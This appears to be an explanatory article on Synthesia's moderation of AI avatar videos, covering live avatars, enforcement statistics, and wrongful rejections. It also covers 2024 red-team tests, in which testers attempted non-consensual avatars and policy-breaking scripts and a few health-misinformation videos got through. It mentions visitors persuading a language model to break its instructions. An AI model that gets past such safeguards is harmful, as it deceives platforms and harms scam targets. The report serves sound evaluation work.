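Live avatars have no script to check before rendering, because their replies are written during the conversation. On 15 July 2026, Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* announced a programming interface that lets Enterprise customers put a live avatar on a website or in an app, where it listens and replies. Customers can connect their own language model to write the replies. By 22 November, Synthesia had opened the interface to anyone with an API key, which customers create in their Synthesia workspace.

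When a visitor asks the avatar a question, the customer's model generates an answer and the customer's software turns it into speech. Synthesia receives the audio, generates a moving face to match and streams the result back into the conversation. Because the answer is generated only moments before the avatar says it, moderating it in advance would require Synthesia to transcribe and assess the audio before the visitor lost patience, which leaves no time for a person to review it.

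Synthesia does not say whether it does anything like this. On its product page, it tells customers who bring their own model that they "keep full control of the conversation", and does not mention moderation. The index to its developer documentation, *Interactive Avatars*, has entries on errors, usage limits and troubleshooting but none on moderation, though it refers to a "bring-your-own responsibility split" between Synthesia and the customer. Farley's statement that Synthesia moderates 100% of its content appears in a guide to finished videos, so it may not cover interactive avatars.

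The contract places much of the responsibility on the customer. The Acceptable Use Policy requires customers to monitor all activity on their account and to moderate how they use avatars. Under the customer terms, a customer's own AI "bots or engines" are not Synthesia's products, and Synthesia does not support them. If Synthesia finds a breach that removing content would fix, it usually asks the customer to remove it first, but it can step in directly when there is a credible risk of harm. The policy's exception for clearly labelled role-play would cover a practice conversation for sales staff, but not a support agent on a public website.

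Customers may not be able to control everything their avatar says in a live chat, because visitors can try to persuade a language model to break its instructions. The avatar may also have a real actor's face, since Synthesia's developer examples use a stock avatar. An actor's avatar that is not allowed to tell viewers how to vote in a recorded video could do so in a live chat, before any moderator has seen the words.

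Synthesia has more control over the managed version, in which it runs the language model itself. It could check each reply as text before the avatar speaks. The product page mentions only that customers can review conversations in their workspace, after the visitor has heard the answer. *Talk, listen, see* (2026), by Synthesia's head of research, describes interactivity as the next chapter of research in AI video, so checking live replies is likely to become more important.

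## How well the rules are enforced

Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from Synthesia itself. Its yearly moderation transparency report, Futuresafe, first appeared in May 2025 with figures for 2024. Voica published the main figures for 2025 in the June 2026 post about Cinder, and the 2024 appeals figures in the announcement of the first report. A "removal" in these figures usually means Synthesia refused to make a video.

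| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Automated removals | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Automated removals as a share of checks | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Manual reviews | 792,586 | 382,792 or 441,086 |
| Manual removals | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Manual removals as a share of reviews | 17.5% | 18.4% or 15.9% |
| Appeals | about 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals granted | 21.5% | about 31% |
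| Accounts closed for repeated violations | not given | 787 |

### Why the software rejected more

The software's removal rate rose by half in a year, possibly because more people tried to make scams or propaganda. Synthesia may also have tightened its filters, so that a script that passed in 2024 failed in 2025. Or the mix of content may have changed. If more clinics and banks signed up, for instance, more scripts would cover medicine and investment, where an honest customer can easily break a rule by choosing the wrong avatar.

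Part of the rise is probably due to software taking over rejections that moderators used to make. Voica describes a deliberate shift towards catching problems earlier. Since every script goes through the automated check first, adding manual and automated removals together gives a fairer comparison. In total, Synthesia removed 453,095 items in 2024, or 6.9% of those checked, and 912,229 in 2025, or 7.9%. The combined rate rose by one percentage point, compared with two and a half for the software alone.

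It isn't clear what counts as an item. In 2025 Voica wrote that the software had checked about 6.5 million videos, but a year later described the same total as items. Moderators treat each edited version of a script as new, so a customer who succeeds on the fourth attempt may account for three removals. The number of people who broke a rule must be smaller than the number of removals, perhaps much smaller.

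Voica gives two different totals for manual review in 2025, writing first that moderators handled 382,792 items and then that the volume reaching human review fell to 441,086. Voica does not explain the difference of 58,294 items, which matches neither the 70,272 manual removals nor the 12,450 appeals. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) repeats both totals without comment.

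The moderators' workload fell by 44% or 52%, depending on which total is used. Whether they rejected a larger or smaller share of what they saw also depends on that total. A larger share would suggest that the software had become better at picking out scripts that needed human review, while a smaller share would suggest that it was sending moderators a higher proportion of harmless material.

Synthesia closed 787 accounts for repeated violations, about one for every 1,160 removals. There may be so few closures because most rejected customers made a mistake and corrected it, because enforcement is lenient, or because abusers move to a new account before Synthesia bans the old one. The count may also exclude accounts that Synthesia closed after one serious breach.

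### How many rejections were wrong

Customers appealed only about 1.4% of rejections in 2025. About 31% of those appeals succeeded, but that rate may not hold for the rejections that nobody appealed. The roughly 3,900 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of all removals.

The true error rate probably lies between 0.4% and 31%. If customers appealed every wrongful rejection, the rate was 0.4%, or fewer than 4,000 wrongful rejections in the year. It was 31%, or about 280,000, if the appeals were typical of all rejections. Customers are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so 31% is probably too high. But 0.4% is probably too low, because a customer with a good case may prefer to change a sentence and resubmit rather than wait up to two days for an answer. Customers on the free demo receive no rejection notice, so they have little chance to object.

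A successful appeal doesn't always mean the original decision was careless, because the customer may have explained a purpose that nobody could have guessed from the script. Synthesia also decides the appeals itself, so the share it grants depends partly on how lenient its reviewers are.

Voica says the 2025 result is what one would expect from a system that catches real violations consistently and leaves room to correct mistakes. That description would fit almost any result, including the previous year's 21.5%. The increase happened while software was taking over decisions from people, so the software may make more of the mistakes that a person can spot on review. Synthesia could test this by publishing separate reversal rates for automated and manual decisions.

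The best-documented example of a confusing rejection comes from a test that Synthesia commissioned in 2024. Its systems rejected an accurate video about current affairs, citing the misinformation policy. The rejection was correct under the 2024 limits on media reporting with stock avatars, but Synthesia accepted that its message should have explained this more clearly. An honest customer who received the same notice would have looked for a factual error rather than a problem with the avatar.

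The testers found two confusing explanations of this kind. Synthesia had recently introduced its appeals process, and in May 2025 Voica wrote that users "receive clear reasons" when it restricts their content. Yet in 2026 Farley was still telling customers to expect only a general reason. General reasons make the rules harder to evade, but they can also leave honest customers unsure why Synthesia restricted their content.

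Synthesia largely concedes that it has wrongly rejected some videos. In April 2026, Voica defended the strict early filters, writing that the company "chose caution over convenience" while AI video was new and the threats were changing quickly. Synthesia says it has since used appeal results to improve its decisions, but Voica doesn't estimate how many legitimate videos the filters blocked.

The 2025 figures mostly describe the system before the 2026 changes, so the next Futuresafe report will be the first to reflect those changes over a full or nearly full year. Its removal rate will be hard to interpret, because a drop could mean that the software rejects fewer harmless scripts or that it lets more harmful ones through.

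### Harmful videos that passed

The Futuresafe figures don't show how many harmful videos Synthesia approved. The company learns of a miss only when someone finds the video, as outsiders did with the propaganda of 2022 and 2023. About 10.7 million of the items checked in 2025 seem to have passed. If one in 10,000 of those broke the rules, Synthesia would have approved more than a thousand prohibited or restricted videos without changing any number in the table.

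Synthesia could estimate the share of approved videos that break its rules by having moderators review a random sample again each year, and it could publish the result. Without such a check, the best available evidence comes from people who deliberately submit scripts that break the rules and count how many get through.

Risky Business Solutions, a threat intelligence and content moderation firm, ran such a test in 2024, Synthesia's first with an outside partner. Two experts spent a month on it and finished in July. One had been an analyst at the US National Security Agency, and the other had worked on influence operations for the US Air Force.

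The scripts went beyond obvious cases such as terrorism. Some were polarising, news-like pieces meant to sway viewers' politics, and others encouraged people to invest in dubious cryptocurrencies. Synthesia says its systems blocked all of these. That is encouraging, because subtle political scripts had got past its moderation in the propaganda cases.

One video containing misinformation about COVID-19 got through because a moderator approved it by mistake after the software had correctly flagged it. Synthesia then asked the testers to concentrate on this area, and they got no more harmful videos past the checks. Far fewer items now reach a moderator, so moderators have fewer chances to make this mistake but also fewer chances to catch the software's mistakes.

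The testers also saw other companies leave accounts open after extreme violations and even refund the customers. Synthesia banned accounts that tried to make bullying content and kept the customers' money, which it regards as a deterrent.

### The test with NIST

Three months later, Synthesia took part in a larger exercise run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held on 24–26 October 2024 alongside a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the organisers picked testers from the 30 highest scorers in an online qualifying round, in which 457 people had enrolled. Companies applied to have their products tested, and the four that took part were Synthesia, Meta, Anote and Robust Intelligence, a security company now owned by Cisco.

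The results for Synthesia come from its own head of security, Martin Tschammer, who attended the testing. The testers began by making custom avatars of themselves, to check that the system accepted legitimate requests. They then tried to create avatars of people who had not consented, including celebrities and politicians. Tschammer reports more than 40 attempts to create avatars and says that the system blocked every one made without consent. That total appears to include the testers' avatars of themselves, so the number of blocked attempts may be well below 40.

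The testers then wrote scripts meant to break six of Synthesia's policies, on violence, hate, illegal goods, politics, banking fraud and medical advice. They made more than 75 attempts, using both stock and custom avatars. Synthesia blocked all but one, a video with potentially confusing claims about sunlight and cancer. The blocked scripts included one that implied suicidal intent without naming it.

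One miss in 75 is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the scripts were typical of what abusers write, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. In each of the two 2024 tests, a health video got through. That may be a coincidence, though false medical claims are hard to recognise without medical knowledge and can look much like the patient information that Synthesia's healthcare customers produce.

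Outsiders cannot check Tschammer's account against the official findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of the systems involved, but that the finished report was never published. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

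The figure of 139 covers all four companies' systems, and The Decoder doesn't say how many concerned Synthesia. The failures it describes involve Meta's language model, or systems that disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. These sound more like chatbot failures than failures of a video tool, so Synthesia's claim of a single miss could be accurate. One tester wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that the group had set out to exploit four systems, including video avatars, "And boy howdy, did we", but doesn't say which systems failed or how often. Kennedy and colleagues don't give results for individual products either.

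### How much such tests can prove

In May 2025 Voica wrote that outside assessments, including both of these tests, had "affirmed the strength and effectiveness" of Synthesia's moderation. That is a strong claim to base on such tests. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found no agreement on what red-team tests should cover, how to run them or how to judge the results. They argue that using such tests to quiet every safety concern "verges on security theater". Kennedy and colleagues are much more enthusiastic about public red-teaming, but they too accept that it is not a complete solution.

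Kennedy and colleagues also raise the criticism that a company's own testers tend to look for harms its developers have already thought of. Bringing in outsiders only partly solved this for Synthesia, because the script test in Arlington followed six of the company's existing policies. The test could show whether Synthesia enforces those policies, but it was unlikely to reveal harms they don't cover. The testers also used dedicated accounts with the head of security present, so Synthesia may have been more alert than usual.

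Synthesia also has certificates showing that it meets International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for information security, privacy and the management of AI systems (ISO 42001). Auditors award these after examining how a company manages its risks, and the certificates do not include a rate of moderation errors. Voica acknowledged in April 2026 that a company needs red-teaming and continued work on enforcement as well as certification.

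### The Belgian broadcaster's investigation

In spring 2026 the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF tested several AI video tools for an investigation called *IA, la fabrique à arnaques* ("AI, the scam factory"). Voica reports that Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist and xenophobic content, and cryptocurrency scams, while several other platforms made all of them. The Next Web calls the result the kind of validation "marketing cannot buy" and describes it in nearly the same words as Voica.

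RTBF's test is more independent than either of the 2024 tests because journalists choose their own targets, whereas Synthesia commissioned one of those tests and applied to join the other. It also compares Synthesia with competitors. But the detailed result again reaches the public through Synthesia, and Voica does not name the other platforms or say how many scripts RTBF tried on each. Refusing a few blatant requests would be weaker evidence than refusing many subtle ones.

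The programme was mainly about fraud. According to its description in AgoraVox's *Deepfakes, fausses plateformes de trading... IA, la fabrique à arnaques* (2026), it covers fake news articles and deepfakes of public figures that lure people into fraudulent investments. Synthesia's rules on consent and investment content cover much of this, and a scammer who wanted to use a celebrity's face would have to get past both the avatar checks and the script checks. But if Voica's account of the other platforms is right, the same scammer could have made the video elsewhere. Synthesia's strictness would then protect its actors and its reputation more than the scams' targets.
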